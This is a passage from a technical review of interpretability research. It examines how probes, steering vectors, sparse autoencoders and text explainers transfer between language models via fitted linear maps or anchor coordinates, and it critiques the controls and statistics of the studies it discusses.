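| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, base versions | Debiased CKA of hidden states | 0.685 | 0.801 (same base) | 0.646 |
| Successive generations from one developer | Overlap of top-scoring tokens | 0.25 | 0.33 (same base) | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Correlation of weight magnitudes | 0.479 | 0.650 (other sizes in one series) | 0.311 |

On every measure, the successor falls between its closer relatives and the unrelated models. Only the CKA result compares hidden states directly, and it is weak evidence because it covers a single pair, one model is about four times the size of the other, and the score is only slightly above the average for unrelated models. Qwen3-1.7B-Base also scored lower with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674) than with Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Fine-tuning usually preserves a model's coordinate system, so this low score more likely reflects a change in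 a few high-variance directions than a new coordinate system.

The absolute values are also hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues gave seven models random weights and still found an average debiased CKA of 0.46, compared with 0.69 after pretraining. Debiasing can't remove similarity that comes from both networks processing the same words. The six-model project's scores across families were far lower, so scores from different studies can't be compared directly.

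Testing only one layer is also risky, because the same pair of models could look closely related or almost unrelated depending on the layer. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) compared models with 28 blocks each, at matching depths. Similarity between same-family models averaged about 0.99 over the first 25 blocks. Similarity between cross-family models fell to about 0.12 at block 13, then returned to a high level by block 21. Masking the most active coordinates raised the minimum to between 0.43 and 0.45.

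Sheng and Lu took a more direct measurement, the cosine distance between the old and new models' final hidden states on the same text. Both models must have the same hidden width, which limited the comparison to three updates: Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3, and Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. They used the distance to predict which questions the new model would get wrong after the old one had answered them correctly. On MMLU-Pro, the AUCs were 0.56, 0.71 and 0.65 respectively. The average distance would be more useful than these predictions for judging alignment. A small average would suggest that the new model had kept the old one's coordinates, although a few coordinates with large values on every text could also produce it.

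*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for individual cells in the network that respond to a particular person or thing. The experiments on Qwen2.5 replicated in Qwen3-8B, but less cleanly. For example, an acronym and its full form still led to closely aligned cells, but activating the right cell gave a less consistent advantage over the controls. Because the search starts over in each model, the results show that a similar mechanism recurs but don't provide a way to find the new cell from the old one.

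### Embedding-model upgrades

Search systems face a version of the same problem when they change embedding models. The index stores the old model's vector for each document, but the new model's query vectors are in different coordinates, so the usual upgrade re-encodes every document. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) instead maps each new query vector into the old model's space, using a map fitted by least squares on a sample of documents that both models have encoded. A probe trained on the old model needs a map in the same direction to be used on the new one.

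*Drift-Adapter* reaches 95% to 99% of the new model's recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) points out that this is the wrong comparison for deciding whether to use an adapter. In its test, the old model already had 94.7% of the new model's recall, so an adapter reaching 95% would deliver almost none of the benefit of upgrading.

The objection also applies to interpretability. A transferred probe may retain most of a native probe's performance and still do no better than the old model and its original probe run on the same text. That baseline is easy to include when the probe detects something in the text itself.

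Other methods avoid converting vectors. In window re-ranking, the old index supplies candidates and the new model encodes and rescores them, so re-encoding happens gradually. In the same test, its recall over the top ten results came within 0.0023 of the new model's after re-encoding 26.4% of the documents. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) starts from a complete set of new vectors and reuses the old index's links between neighbouring documents, repairing those that no longer fit. This method relies on documents keeping their neighbours, which can happen even when every coordinate changes.

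These results are encouraging for fitted maps, but they come from models built for search, which produce one vector per text. They don't show that a map would work for individual tokens in the middle layers of a language model.

### A comparison that would isolate the generation

None of these studies compares a generation pair, a same-base pair and a cross-family pair using the same kind of map, the same text and models of matched size. Matching size is important because size can affect the error as much as ancestry does. When Sudakov and colleagues mapped other models into Llama 3.1 8B, the error on validation prompts was 0.132 from Llama 3.2 3B, 0.145 from Llama 3.2 1B and 0.143 from the unrelated Qwen2.5 7B, so the smallest related model did no better than the larger unrelated one.

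A suitable test could use Qwen3-8B as the target and three sources: Qwen3-8B-Base for the same base, Qwen2.5-7B for the previous generation and Llama 3.1 8B for another family. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B came out within two months of each other in 2024, so neither has much advantage from being newer. Researchers would run all four models on the same text and keep only the positions where every tokenizer has a boundary. The character offsets that Gorbett and Jana use would identify them. They would then reduce each source to the same number of dimensions, fit a ridge map at several depths, and choose the penalty separately for each pair. The share of variance predicted on new text, $R^2$, would place the generation between the two controls:

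$$g = \frac{R^2_{\text{generation}} - R^2_{\text{cross-family}}}{R^2_{\text{same base}} - R^2_{\text{cross-family}}}$$

A value near 0 would mean the previous generation is no easier to map than a model from another company, and a value near 1 would mean it is as easy to map as the target's own base. The retention of a transferred probe could replace $R^2$ in the same formula.

One trio would not be enough. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved monitoring probes between six models and found that success depended more on which model was the source or target than on whether the two shared a family. The Qwen trio also favors Qwen2.5 over Llama, because only Qwen2.5 shares the target's tokenizer. Repeating the test with Qwen3.5-4B as the target and Qwen3-4B as the previous generation would remove that advantage, since those two have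 different tokenizers. It would also introduce linear attention, so a lower $g$ could come from either the different tokenizers or the linear attention.

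## Probes and steering vectors carried across by a fitted map

In 2025 several groups used fitted maps to transfer steering vectors and reported good results, but some of their tests were easier to pass than they look.

### Concept vectors and the texts used to fit the map

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, worked with the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They made steering vectors for eleven concepts, including happiness, fear and survival instinct, and moved each vector between every pair of models. Their map was a least-squares matrix with no offset or ridge penalty. In the main experiment, they fitted it on the same contrasting texts they had used to make the steering vector.

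The transferred vectors did almost exactly as well as the model's own. On multiple-choice questions about survival instinct, Llama 2 gave the matching answer a probability of 33.86% without steering. Its own vector raised this to 60.00%, the one transferred from Qwen2 to 59.95% and the one transferred from Llama 3.1 to 59.97%.

Agreement this close is suspicious, because the regression can produce it without any similarity between the models. Let the rows of $S$ and $T$ be the source and target states for the fitting texts. For seven of the concepts, the steering vector is a difference between two averages, so the source's vector is $v_s = S^\top a$ and the target's own is $v_t = T^\top a$. Here $a$ has one entry per text, $1/n$ for each of the $n$ texts that show the concept and $-1/n$ for each of the $n$ that don't. Applying the least-squares map to the source's vector gives

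$$M v_s = T^\top S\,(S^\top S)^{+} S^\top a = T^\top P a$$

where $+$ marks the pseudo-inverse and $P$ finds the closest approximation to $a$ that a linear probe could compute from the source's states. If a probe can reproduce the labels exactly, then $Pa = a$ and the mapped vector is simply the target's own vector. This is guaranteed when there are fewer texts than source dimensions and no text's state is a combination of the others. It would happen even if the source's states were random numbers.

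For happiness, fear and two other concepts, Huang and colleagues used the main direction of variation among the differences instead of their average. The match need not be exact for these concepts, but if the map fits every text, the transferred vector is still built from the target's own differences for the concept.

A second experiment is more informative. They fitted the map on texts for a different concept, so it could no longer reproduce the target's labelled states. GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each answer expressed the emotion, from 0 to 10. The last two columns average over the two source models:

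| Target and concept | No steering | Own vector | Transferred, map from the concept's texts | Transferred, map from another concept's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, happiness | 5.56 | 8.52 | 9.04 | 6.03 |
| Qwen2, happiness | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.49 | 5.65 |
| Llama 3.1, happiness | 5.51 | 8.74 | 8.53 | 7.20 |
| Llama 2, fear | 5.74 | 7.26 | 8.40 | 5.60 |
| Qwen2, fear | 3.20 | 6.26 | 8.21 | 3.42 |
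| Llama 3.1, fear | 4.86 | 9.28 | 8.49 | 6.10 |

With the unrelated map, the total gain over no steering was only about 29% of what native vectors achieve. The multiple-choice concepts transferred much better. For survival instinct in Llama 2, the transferred vectors reached 61% and 64%. The seven multiple-choice concepts share a question format, so the data used to fit a map on one probably contains much of the variation that matters for the others.

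Huang and colleagues conclude that one linear map works for many concepts, and count 17 failures out of 216 with maps fitted on unrelated texts. But their table has only 108 transferred results, and 22 of them are worse than no steering, compared with 10 when the map was fitted on the concept's own texts.

A control experiment replaced the map with a random matrix. The probabilities mostly ended up near 50%, which is what guessing would give. A random matrix can make a vector far too long, so this result may show only that adding a large enough vector breaks the model. A random vector of the same length as the transferred vector would be a better comparison.

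### Small models steering larger ones

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed a reason why such transfers should work. If two models share a tokenizer and training data, both may learn the same underlying features, and each model's hidden states may represent a different linear transformation of those features. An affine map should then convert one model's hidden states into the other's at suitable layers.

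They fitted such a map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B on ten million tokens of general text, which avoids the problem of fitting on the steering data. A direction for dogs, transferred from the 2B model, made the 9B model write about dogs. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, the 9B model's preferences under transferred vectors correlated strongly with its preferences under its own vectors.

That correlation is hard to interpret because it compares the two conditions question by question. Two vectors that had no effect would give a perfect correlation, since the model's answers would be the same in both conditions. Comparing the native vector with a random one would show how much of the agreement comes from the steering. Bello and colleagues also add the map's offset to each transferred vector, although the offset should cancel when mapping a displacement. Every transferred vector therefore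 contains the same added term.

Their supporting evidence from sparse autoencoders is weaker still. They took published dictionaries for the two models, each with 16,384 directions, and fitted a matrix to turn the 9B dictionary into the 2B one. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, which they consider small. But if every direction has length 1, as is usual, the whole 2B dictionary has a norm of only $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. The 9B dictionary has 3,584 columns, and regression on that many unrelated columns would explain a fraction of about 3,584/16,384, leaving an error of 113. The fit is therefore about as good as chance, which makes sense because the two dictionaries number their features independently. (Random matrices left much larger errors in their comparison, probably because the entries were larger to begin with.)

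Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors for several purposes, including removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model during training. They relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder. Bello and colleagues report that affine maps gave mixed or negative results in that study, and note that Oozeer's group trained its maps on the same data that produced the steering vectors. Part of the success may therefore have the same explanation as in Huang and colleagues' first experiment.

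Chen, Merullo and colleagues stitched small models to larger ones and also used their maps to transfer vectors that make a model write in a particular language. The vectors worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. These models share a tokenizer and most of their training data, so they meet the conditions that Bello and colleagues specify, but how well a vector transfers still depends on the concept.

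### Probing and steering with equal side effects

In the most careful comparison, Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering vectors between the same three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B) and compared them with each model's own. They fitted the maps on neutral Wikipedia text, so the maps contained no information about the concepts.

They first asked which direction works best for each purpose within a single model. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average states of the two classes, and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance of the states within each class. They tested the directions

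$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

for many values of $\lambda$. A moderate $\lambda$ reduces the weight of directions along which texts of the same class differ a lot, while a very large $\lambda$ gives the plain mean difference. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had a moderate $\lambda$ and an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89, but it was often the better steering vector. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe steered the models only 21% to 64% as strongly.

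Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so a fair comparison between steering vectors has to hold fixed how much they disturb unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker measured this disturbance as the average KL divergence in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. For each model and concept, they compared all vectors at the same small divergence, between 0.001 and 0.003 nats. They measured the steering effect as the change in either the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the best false one, or the log-odds of positive over negative words.

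For each pair, the table gives the share of the target's native performance that a transferred tool kept. The probe figures count only performance above chance:

| Source to target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
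| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probes kept 81% to 91% and the steering vectors 44% to 93%, with the steering vectors keeping less than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Before running the experiments, Sadeghi and Becker defined strong sharing as at least 80% and weak sharing as under 50%. By that standard, one case shows strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering, two show strong sharing for both, and nine are inconclusive. The cases are also far from independent, because each model appears in four of the six pairs.

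The probe results are still impressive for models from three companies with different tokenizers. In the six-model project, a sentiment probe transferred between a small Gemma and a small Qwen had only chance accuracy. That project used much smaller models and different maps, so we can't tell which change mattered.

The gap between probe transfer and steering transfer is wider for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, collected six answers per question, and trained a probe to predict whether none of the six would be correct. The matching steering vector pushes the model towards saying that it doesn't know. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of native performance. On uncertain errors, meaning wrong answers that the model rarely repeats when asked again, transferred steering vectors produced 30% to 79% as many extra abstentions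 as native ones.

Even those steering figures overstate the transfer, because a random direction with the same side effect also raised the abstention rate on these questions, by 7 percentage points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma. Subtracting that rise from both the transferred and the native effect lowers the share kept to between 14% and 71%. The vector carried from Llama to Qwen raised abstentions by 12 points, only 3 more than the random direction did. The truthfulness and sentiment figures may need a similar correction.

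### Why reading can transfer better than steering

Part of the gap comes from the scale. AUC can't exceed 1, so a very good probe can lose a lot of its separation between the classes before the AUC drops much. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the distance between the class averages in standard deviations is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe with an AUC of 0.97 that loses a third of $d'$ still has an AUC of about 0.90, which counts as 84% retention. Measured by $d'$, the probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65% to 79%. That is still more than steering kept in 9 of 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness.

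Map errors also affect the two tools differently. A transferred probe uses the map to predict a single number, the score that the source's probe would have given. Errors that don't change this score are harmless, and least squares minimises this kind of prediction error. Steering adds the whole mapped vector to the target's hidden state. Any component that points the wrong way adds side effects without helping, so the useful component has to be weaker to keep the total side effect within the permitted limit.

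Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple version of this argument within a single model. They predicted a vector's effect from the strength that the side-effect limit allows and the vector's cosine with the mean difference, and the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher. In 10 of the 12 transfers, the mapped vector had a cosine of only 0.53 to 0.81 with the target's own mean difference, so some loss is expected.

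Reading a concept is also less demanding than steering with it because the concept can be detected along many directions. Positive reviews differ from negative ones in vocabulary and topic as well as tone, and a probe can use any of these differences as long as they still correlate with sentiment in the test texts. Steering has to change something that the later layers use. In Gemma, however, the mean differences steer the model even though they are almost useless as probes, with AUCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment.

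These explanations don't establish that the models differ more in how they use a concept than in how they represent it. The maps were much less accurate on the concept texts than on neutral text, and steering may simply suffer more from a poor map. Steering also depends on the choice of source vector. For sentiment, a direction partway between the best probe and the mean difference steered the target 79% to 120% as strongly as the target's own mean difference. This direction beat the transferred mean difference in all six pairs for sentiment, but in only two of six for truthfulness.

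### Behaviours in shared anchor coordinates

Kim and Han transferred probes and vectors between models without fitting a map. They described each state by its cosine similarity to each of 300 anchor prompts. They studied ten behaviours, including sycophancy, toxicity and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B. For each behaviour, they converted each model's mean difference into anchor coordinates and compared the results across models. The average cosine similarity was 0.79 among the first four models and 0.19 between those models and Gemma.

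Agreement varied a lot by behaviour. Among the first four models, the average cosine was 0.94 for mathematics but 0.57 for science. With Gemma, the cosine was about 0.62 for mathematics and slightly negative for science and factual questions.

To test detection, they left out one model at a time and trained a classifier on the anchor coordinates of the other four. On the left-out model, the average AUC was 0.95 for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and 0.74 for Gemma. They did not report native probes for comparison, so retention can't be calculated.

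Some of these classifiers may also be detecting the dataset instead of the behaviour. For example, the positive examples for toxicity are online comments and the negative ones are news articles. The average AUC for the first four models was 0.985 on the four behaviours whose positive and negative examples come from different benchmarks, and about 0.92 on the six that use a single benchmark, with 0.88 for sentiment and 0.77 for telling anger from joy.

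Kim and Han did include native and random vectors in their steering tests. With Mistral as the target, they measured how much the output changed between a strong push against the concept and an equally strong push towards it. The transferred vector moved sentiment by 0.230, compared with 0.497 for the native vector and 0.074 for a random one. On a scale from joy to anger, the changes were 0.529, 1.169 and −0.120. The transferred vectors therefore had more effect than random ones, but less than half the effect of native ones. Kim and Han matched the vectors by length rather than by side effects, so these shares aren't directly comparable with Sadeghi and Becker's.

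Steering doesn't work for every behaviour, even with native vectors. Steering Mistral in either direction reduced its accuracy on mathematics from 64% to under 10%, and a random vector reduced it by nearly as much. Neither the native nor the transferred vector had a consistent effect on social bias. Transferred vectors generally worked for refusal, as they did in several of the other studies.

### Why Gemma fails with anchors but not with ridge regression

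Anchor coordinates did poorly with Gemma, while probes transferred into and out of Gemma by ridge regression kept 86% to 91%. The scale of Gemma's hidden states may explain the poor anchor results, but their overall length can't, because a cosine ignores it. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, a typical Gemma state had a length of about 40,000, compared with about 10 for Llama and 40 for Qwen.

Uneven scale could be a problem for the anchor method, which compares cosines without rescaling the states. For example, if the second number carries the concept, the centred states $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have opposite values for it, but their cosine is $99/101$, or 0.98, because the first number dominates. Dividing the first number by 10 reduces the cosine to 0. Ridge regression can learn such a rescaling.

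Sadeghi and Becker's results fit this explanation and suggest that how the direction is computed matters as well as the map. Their successful probes had already reduced the weight of high-variance directions. When they used Gemma's raw mean difference as a probe and transferred it by ridge regression, its AUC in the other models was only 0.52 to 0.58. For sentiment, mean differences mapped into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, while regularised directions reached up to 0.64. Kim and Han compared raw mean differences, so they may have found low similarity for the same reason.

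With regularised probes, a Procrustes map, which cannot rescale anything, kept 89% and 90% on truthfulness when mapping into Gemma, as much as ridge regression did. On sentiment it kept 57% and 76%, while ridge regression kept 86% and 91%. So rescaling helped with sentiment but made no difference for truthfulness.

Kim and Han's detection results support the same conclusion. Classifiers trained on the other four models did badly on Gemma, but one trained only on Gemma reached an average AUC of 0.92 on Mistral. The shared information must therefore be present in Gemma's anchor coordinates. A classifier trained on Gemma can learn to ignore a large irrelevant component that distorts the scores of classifiers whose training data lacked it.

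This remains a hypothesis, partly because the two studies used different model generations, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B. One check would be to equalise the variance of the main directions in each model before computing the cosines and see whether the similarity rises above 0.19. Fitting ridge maps to Gemma 2 9B on the same prompts would show whether the difference comes from the method or the model.

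### Probes for hallucination

Sudakov and colleagues tested MATCHA, their learned mixture of layers, on a harder kind of probe. They trained linear probes to detect hallucinations on trivia questions from TriviaQA, then applied them to hidden states mapped in from another model. With MATCHA, the average AUC was 0.66 to 0.69, depending on which model had more layers. Matching layers by relative depth gave 0.65 to 0.66, and the older Command-V method gave 0.59 to 0.61.

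These scores are well above chance but too low for a reliable monitor. The main comparison doesn't include the probe's AUC on the model it was trained on, so the low scores could come from the map or from the difficulty of the task.

As with an upgrade, a transferred error probe may also predict the mistakes of the model it was trained on. Sadeghi and Becker found that 9% to 63% of one model's confident errors were also confident errors in another, depending on the pair of models.

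### Transferring a capability

In their Master Key Hypothesis, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that capabilities such as step-by-step reasoning correspond to directions in a small subspace, and that a linear map can carry these directions between models.

The method compares two versions of a source model, one that shows the capability and one that doesn't. The versions may differ only in their prompts, or they may be a base model and its post-trained successor. The average difference between their hidden states is the capability direction. To transfer it, the method reduces the source and target states to a few main directions each and fits a small matrix between them. It then adds the mapped direction at every layer of the target, keeping the length of each hidden state unchanged. These steps need no labelled examples, but the steering strength and other settings are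 chosen on a development set.

The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, when base models receive a prompt that asks only for the final answer. The middle column shows what happens if the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning instead:

| Target | Answer-only prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Answer-only prompt with transferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 9.2% | 64.4% | 56.0% (from 14B) |
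| Qwen1.5 14B | 16.0% | 77.3% | 74.4% (from 7B) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10.0% | 53.8% | 63.4% (from 1B), 36.1% (from 13B) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.8% | 13.3% | 9.5% (from 9B) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.0% | 66.6% | 60.1% (from 2B) |

Adding the direction has mostly the same effect as prompting the model to "think step by step". It barely helped Gemma 2 2B, which doesn't benefit much from the prompt either. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method brings out abilities the target model already has but cannot add missing ones.

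They also tried to transfer the mathematical ability that post-training adds. A direction from Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score from 61.1% to 71.3% on the mathematics part of AGIEval, a collection of exam questions. They present this as surpassing post-training, because the post-trained 14B model scored 67.8%. But in their tests that model scored below the post-trained 4B model on all four benchmarks, so something in the set-up probably held it back. The transferred direction raised the base model's score by an average of 6.4 points across the four benchmarks.

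The steered models also started their answers with a much narrower range of words. Sinii and colleagues found that a vector can raise mathematics scores considerably just by changing the first word or making a model's choices less random. Comparing the results with those from a random direction, or from one that only sharpens the predictions, would show how much of the gain depends on transferring anything about mathematics.

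### What the studies compared and how much data they used

The studies differ in their yardsticks, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between them:

| Study | Data for the map | Native tool or other yardstick | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Texts for the same or another concept | Native vectors | No steering, no map, random matrix |
| Bello and colleagues | 10 million tokens | Native vectors | No steering |
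| Sadeghi and Becker | 12,800 neutral texts | Native probes and vectors | Wrong transfer rule, random direction for "unknown" |
| Kim and Han | 300 anchor prompts | Native vectors for steering | Random direction |
| Sudakov and colleagues | About 1,000 conversations | Native vectors for steering | Other maps |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | A small set of unlabelled prompts | Step-by-step prompt, post-trained model | No steering |

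The strongest claims that transferred vectors match native ones come from Huang and colleagues, who fitted their map on data that included the target's states for the concept, and from Bello and colleagues, who tested two sizes of one model line. Across families, with maps or anchors chosen independently of the concept, transferred vectors usually had a weaker effect than native ones.

More fitting data doesn't always help much. Kim and Han's detection AUC on Mistral was 0.952 with 75 anchors, 0.956 with 300 and 0.959 with 600. Using one source model instead of four lowered the AUC only to 0.938 on average. But their classifiers need only enough information to separate broad kinds of text, while a general map has far more to estimate.

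When the labelled texts still exist, transferring a single direction saves little work. Kim and Han computed each native vector from 100 pairs of examples, so building one directly on the target takes 200 short runs of the model. Fitting Sadeghi and Becker's maps required running 12,800 texts through both models. A map is worthwhile when the labels are gone or private, or when one map can serve many tools. A map that serves many tools has to work for concepts that nobody checked during fitting, and Huang and colleagues got their weakest results on such concepts.

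## Sparse autoencoders and text explainers carried across by a fitted map

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a harder test of a fitted map than a single probe or steering vector. Each feature works like a probe when the SAE encodes a hidden state and like a steering vector when the SAE reconstructs it. Moving a dictionary of 16,384 features therefore means moving 16,384 probes and 16,384 steering vectors with the same maps. Text explainers, which are language models trained to describe hidden states in words, are an equally hard test because they also read the whole state.

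### Folding two maps into an SAE

For a small model with hidden state $a$, an SAE computes

$$f(a) = \sigma(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f(a) + b_d$$

Each row of $W_e$ detects one feature, $\sigma$ sets all but a few feature strengths to zero, and each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction.

The affine maps that Chen and colleagues fitted for stitching run both ways. They turn a large model's state $h$ into $M_\downarrow h + c_\downarrow$ and a small model's state $a$ into $M_\uparrow a + c_\uparrow$. To use the SAE on the large model, one could map each state down, run the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up:

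$$f'(h) = \sigma\big(W_e(M_\downarrow h + c_\downarrow) + b_e\big) = \sigma\big((W_e M_\downarrow)\,h + (W_e c_\downarrow + b_e)\big)$$

$$\hat{h} = M_\uparrow\big(W_d f'(h) + b_d\big) + c_\uparrow = (M_\uparrow W_d)\,f'(h) + (M_\uparrow b_d + c_\uparrow)$$

The right-hand sides have the form of an ordinary SAE, with the bracketed terms as its weights, so a few matrix multiplications give an SAE for the large model without further training. An encoder row $w$ becomes $M_\downarrow^\top w$ and a decoder column $d$ becomes $M_\uparrow d$. These are the same rules used to move probes and steering vectors, respectively. Each feature keeps its index, so its old description is at least a first guess about what it does in the large model.

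The new SAE can use only part of the large model's space. In Gemma 2, $M_\downarrow$ turns 3,584 numbers into 2,304, so there are at least 1,280 independent directions along which $h$ can change without affecting any feature. As in stitching, $M_\uparrow$ puts every reconstruction in a 2,304-dimensional slice of the large space. A bigger dictionary wouldn't help, because its features would pass through the same two matrices.

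Chen and colleagues tested transferred SAEs without any tuning. The last column of the table comes from their stitching results, and shows what happens when the large model's states are mapped down and back up with no SAE in between:

| Small and large model | Unexplained variance, original SAE on small model | Unexplained variance, transferred SAE on large model | Loss added by original SAE | Loss added by transferred SAE | Loss added by the two maps alone |
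|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

These figures show that the transferred SAEs are poor substitutes for trained ones. In Pythia 160M, a loss increase of 2.16 means the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of almost nine. The figures can't be used to calculate retention, because the comparison has no native SAE for the large model.

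Chen and colleagues give the narrow subspace as a partial explanation. It may be enough for Gemma, where the loss from the maps and the SAE's original loss add up to 0.80, close to the observed 0.85. But for Pythia and GPT-2 the sums are only 0.51 and 0.12, far below the observed 2.16 and 0.96, so something else must cause most of the loss. The mapped-down states probably differ from those the SAE was trained on.

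The Pythia and GPT-2 SAEs use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so small differences can change which features are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single features in public TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, and this changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Errors in a map could similarly push features across the cutoff.

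### The transferred SAE as a starting point

The transferred SAE became more useful when Chen and colleagues trained it further on the large model. In Pythia 160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than an SAE that started from random weights. This includes the computation for the map, which took about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ floating-point operations, compared with $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for a full SAE training run.

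The saving depends on already having an SAE for the small model. Training that SAE took $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, so training it only to get the large model's SAE would be wasteful. If the 30% to 50% saving held for a full run, building SAEs for both models would take about 18% to 30% less computation in total.

The advantage of a transferred start may also shrink with scale. Chen and colleagues fitted power laws for how reconstruction error falls with computation. For Pythia, the exponent was 0.14 with a transferred start and 0.16 with a random one. For GPT-2, the exponents were 0.10 and 0.15. The transferred start is ahead at first but improves more slowly, so the fitted curves eventually cross, though the fits are too rough to locate the crossing. A transferred SAE also inherits the original's dead features, which never activate, and many of them stayed dead in these experiments.

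### Which features transfer

For sparse probing, Chen and colleagues chose the features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples of a concept, and trained a classifier on only those features. They used between 1 and 50 features on each of eight yes-or-no datasets. Then they applied the classifier trained on Pythia 70M to the same transferred features in Pythia 160M.

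Without retraining, the classifier beat one based on random features on most datasets, but did badly on datasets about code and language identification. Retraining it on the same features brought its accuracy almost level with that of a native SAE's features, so the information had survived, though probably at different feature strengths. A probe on the full hidden state came close to a native probe without retraining, so an SAE that misses half the variance can still be good enough to detect some concepts.

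Steering vectors for some languages may transfer poorly because the map was fitted mostly on English web pages. After transfer from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the German vector made 83% of answers German, compared with 85% for the native vector. The Greek vector made only 4% of answers Greek, compared with 87% for the native vector. Languages that were more common in the web text generally transferred better.

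Chen and colleagues compared structural and semantic features. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping its structure but changing its content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active in the original and all five rewrites, and semantic otherwise. They then measured how closely each feature's contribution to next-token predictions in the small model matched its transferred version's contribution in the large model.

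In GPT-2, structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings. The test supports this only indirectly, because every feature in it comes from the small model, so it can't detect concepts that only the large model has. Frequency is another possible explanation. A feature active in all six versions of a sentence is probably common, and least squares fits common patterns better than rare ones.

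They also followed three features with known functions from GPT-2 small to medium. Two mainly affect how confident the model's prediction is, and both kept the properties that identify such features. The third makes a later attention head attend to the start-of-text marker, which effectively switches the head off. In GPT-2 medium it did this to a head but also had the opposite effect. With so many heads to search, finding one that behaves as expected is weak evidence that the function transferred.

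### How much SAEs for the same model disagree

If a transferred SAE has different features from a native one, the map may not be the cause. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave the same match, with cosines of at least 0.7.

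SAEs from different training runs shared only 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, and 30% on a Llama 8B model, where the dictionary had 131,000 features. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Many unmatched features still had good descriptions, so each training run evidently finds some meaningful features that the others miss.

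Agreement depends on the method, and was far lower still between Borobia and colleagues' SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs overlapped less with larger dictionaries and more with longer training, and that TopK SAEs were less stable than older designs. They also learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same random seed, so comparisons within that collection may overstate how well independently trained SAEs agree.

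Li's study measured how much of an attribution graph survives a change of seed. The graph is a matrix of how strongly each feature at one layer affects each feature's encoder score at the next:

$$G = E J D$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions at the earlier layer, $J$ describes how a small change in the hidden state passes through the model to the next layer, and the rows of $E$ detect that next layer's features. Li compared six SAE pairs for Pythia 70M that differed in random seed, and scored how much of one pair's graph could be reproduced from another's. A perfect reproduction scores 1, and an empty graph scores 0.

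Matching features one to one gave 0.22, while writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other seed gave 0.57. The algebra shows why combinations can work. If $D_1 = D_2 P$ and $E_1 = R E_2$ for two sparse matrices $P$ and $R$, then

$$G_1 = E_1 J D_1 = R\,(E_2 J D_2)\,P = R\,G_2\,P$$

so one graph can be calculated from the other even if no individual features match. For only 20% of the feature directions was a single direction from the other seed a good enough fit.

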